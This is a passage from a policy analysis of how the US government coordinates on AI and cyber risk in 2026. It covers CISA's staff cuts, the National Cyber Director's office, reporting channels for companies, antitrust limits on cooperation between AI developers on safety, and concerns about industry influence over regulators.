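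CISA had only a small part in the response to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Other agencies got access to the model before CISA did. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early White House calls with technology companies but had little influence, one source told Axios. Another source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". CISA had also not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

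Cuts like these also leave companies with fewer officials they know. A company that has just found hackers in its network is more likely to call an official it knows than a general phone number. An industry source told Axios that the departures had made it harder to know whom to share information with, and that the remaining staff seemed less free to work with companies or coordinate with other agencies.

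Some experts doubted that CISA was effective even before the cuts. Officials interviewed by CyberScoop acknowledged some duplication, but most thought the administration had cut far more than necessary (*Gottumukkala out, Andersen in as acting CISA director*).

The administration has since started to reverse course. CISA planned to fill 329 essential jobs and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has said the agency needs about 600 more people. But new staff will need time to build the relationships that their predecessors had with companies.

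### Doubts about the White House cyber office

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 so that one person in the White House would coordinate cybersecurity policy. Sean Cairncross, who became director in August 2025, told senators that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. Many professionals in the field, including a previous director, supported him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

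The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, has about 85 employees and little power over other agencies. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent began pushing for action on AI because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Neither man had advance notice when Trump called off the signing of his AI order in May. Nextgov/FCW reported that two policy officials had left the office and that morale there was low, partly because of how the office had handled AI.

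Cairncross left on 19 November, after a week of major technology outages. RedState's *Resigned or Fired?* (2026) says reports conflicted on whether he resigned or Trump fired him. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* cites a source who told the Wall Street Journal that Trump thought Cairncross could not do the job effectively. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took over as acting director.

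Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, as it did for the US Trade Representative on trade policy. The office would also get power over agencies' cybersecurity spending. These powers could settle disputes between departments, especially if the director could withhold money. They would help less when a president makes decisions without telling the director, as Trump did in May.

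### Whom a company should call

Amazon's experience in June shows how confusing the government's division of responsibility for AI safety has become. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's new model to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). One source said companies trusted him as a "sober actor". The Commerce Department then issued the order against Anthropic. A small security firm with the same concerns probably could not have reached a cabinet secretary.

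Horizon, which places technical experts in government, mapped the agencies' roles in June 2026. Based on that map and later events, a company might face the following choices:

| What the company has found | Main contact | Why the choice is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in widely used software | Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse | CISA also warns the public about such flaws |
| A way past a model's safeguards | CAISI, which tests safeguards | The NSA decides which hacking models need a review |
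| An attempt to steal model weights | The FBI, which investigates break-ins | The NSA helps companies to secure their models |
| Model answers that could help build a nuclear weapon | NNSA | CAISI coordinates testing across agencies |
| A foreign employee whose access might count as an export | The Bureau of Industry and Security | The law on access to models is unsettled |

Most of these overlaps have a good explanation. The NSA and the FBI, for example, do different jobs. But the company has to understand the differences during an emergency. The organizations and officials involved also keep changing. Since June, Trump has created the Super Intelligence Force, Cairncross has left, and Stephen Miller has become White House chief of staff.

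A single office could receive any report and pass it on within a fixed time. Companies could also run such a contact point themselves. CSET suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could act as one for national security agencies, or that AI companies could set up an information sharing and analysis center, which other industries use to exchange warnings about hackers. A contact point run by the industry would stay in place when officials change. But the Forum has only six members and does not include xAI. Its members are also competitors, which raises a legal problem.

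### Competition law

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict what they sell. An agreement to delay a dangerous model restricts what companies sell, even if safety is the only reason for it. Both the government and the companies' customers can sue, and customers who win can receive three times their losses.

In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on how companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust laws. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating, even where their fears are unfounded. The two federal antitrust agencies issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000, but these stopped being their joint position in 2024.

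The risk depends heavily on what the companies do together. Felstead describes several forms of cooperation, and four of them show the range:

| Cooperation | Benefit for safety | How it might harm competition |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | Finds problems the developer missed | Testers might learn about unreleased products |
| Reporting accidents to one another | Others can avoid the same mistake | Reports might reveal a company's plans |
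| Sharing computing power for safety tests | Smaller developers can test more thoroughly | Companies might coordinate their investments |
| Agreeing to pause at a danger threshold | Gives everyone time to investigate | Customers wait longer and have fewer products to choose from |

Companies seem to run little risk of an antitrust lawsuit when they test each other's models or share information, as long as they leave out prices, launch dates and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. In March of that year, the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. Neither is known to have led to an antitrust case. A company that wants to keep an accident quiet may also use antitrust law as an excuse.

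A joint pause is much riskier. The leading companies could also abuse it by setting a threshold that their own models had already passed safely and then using that threshold to hold back a newcomer.

Felstead proposes new guidance and laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. An exemption for AI, similar to the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, could cover jailbreaks, accidents, testing methods and signs of attempted theft. It should exclude prices, customers and product plans. A pause could require approval from a public body, which would hear from smaller competitors and set an end date. Congress has good reason to pass the information-sharing exemption even if the legal risk is low, because it would have little downside and would remove companies' excuse for not sharing.

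### Industry influence

Another danger is that companies and officials work together too closely. Officials who rely on a company for knowledge may gradually start to see problems as the company does, even without bribery. Economists call this regulatory capture. CAISI's testers need companies to keep giving them access to models, so they have a reason to avoid findings that would end the relationship.

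Officials' moves to AI companies add to the concern. Kelly went from the American institute to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on technology, took a job at OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Officials who hope for such a job may hesitate to antagonise the company, though neither move shows that Kelly or Ball favoured their future employer.

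Outside funding can raise similar questions. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The staff later supported policies that Anthropic also supported, and some people have called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The staff may have believed in those policies. Outside money can help government recruit despite its low pay, but it also leaves the public unsure whose views the staff represent.

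Companies also influence policy directly. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly claimed to speak for the industry when he persuaded Trump to drop the May signing. Technology investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang sit on the president's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs. Trump has asked the council for a report on AI's risks.

Industry pressure is not always bad for policy. According to reporting cited by Just Security, officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but companies objected and the June order did not include the ban. Such a ban could have removed many of the people who work on safeguards, and the companies were well placed to know that.

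The industry also gains influence through election spending. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Together, these sums would fund CAISI for more than 14 years at its present budget. They cover only money raised before most of the campaign, not total spending on the November elections.

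The two groups spent money pushing for different policies, so a member of Congress deciding whether to strengthen CAISI now has to consider the reaction of well-funded groups on both sides. Public funding for campaigns or stricter limits on donations would reduce that pressure, but American courts have struck down many such limits as restrictions on free speech. Faster disclosure of who paid for what is more realistic, though it would help only if voters noticed the information.

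### The case for keeping some distance

Car safety is an example of a more distant relationship between government and industry. The Associated Press describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. The agency can publish a bad result without worrying that the manufacturer will stop cooperating, because it can get a car without the manufacturer's help.

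AI testers can't fully copy this, because their most useful tests have relied on access that only the developer can give. Gary McGraw, who heads a nonprofit that studies the security of machine learning, wants regulators to look inside the models. He told Goldman that he worries about foxes guarding a chicken house after they "designed and constructed it in secret". Regulators would need a legal right of access, like the one the EU's AI Office has, to look inside without depending on the companies.

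A tester that companies cannot influence may still face pressure from politicians. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, fears that the administration wants to use evaluations as a political tool. The tester might soften its findings to please the White House, or toughen them to punish a company the president dislikes.

One solution is to separate the people who help companies from the people who judge them. Engineers on the first team could work with a developer every day and keep its secrets. A second team, with its own budget and a duty to publish, could then test the finished model and decide whether it met the standard. This would cost more and duplicate some work, and the second team would start out knowing less. The second team would also need a legal right to see the first team's records. Otherwise, companies could disclose their weaknesses only to the first team to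 keep them secret.
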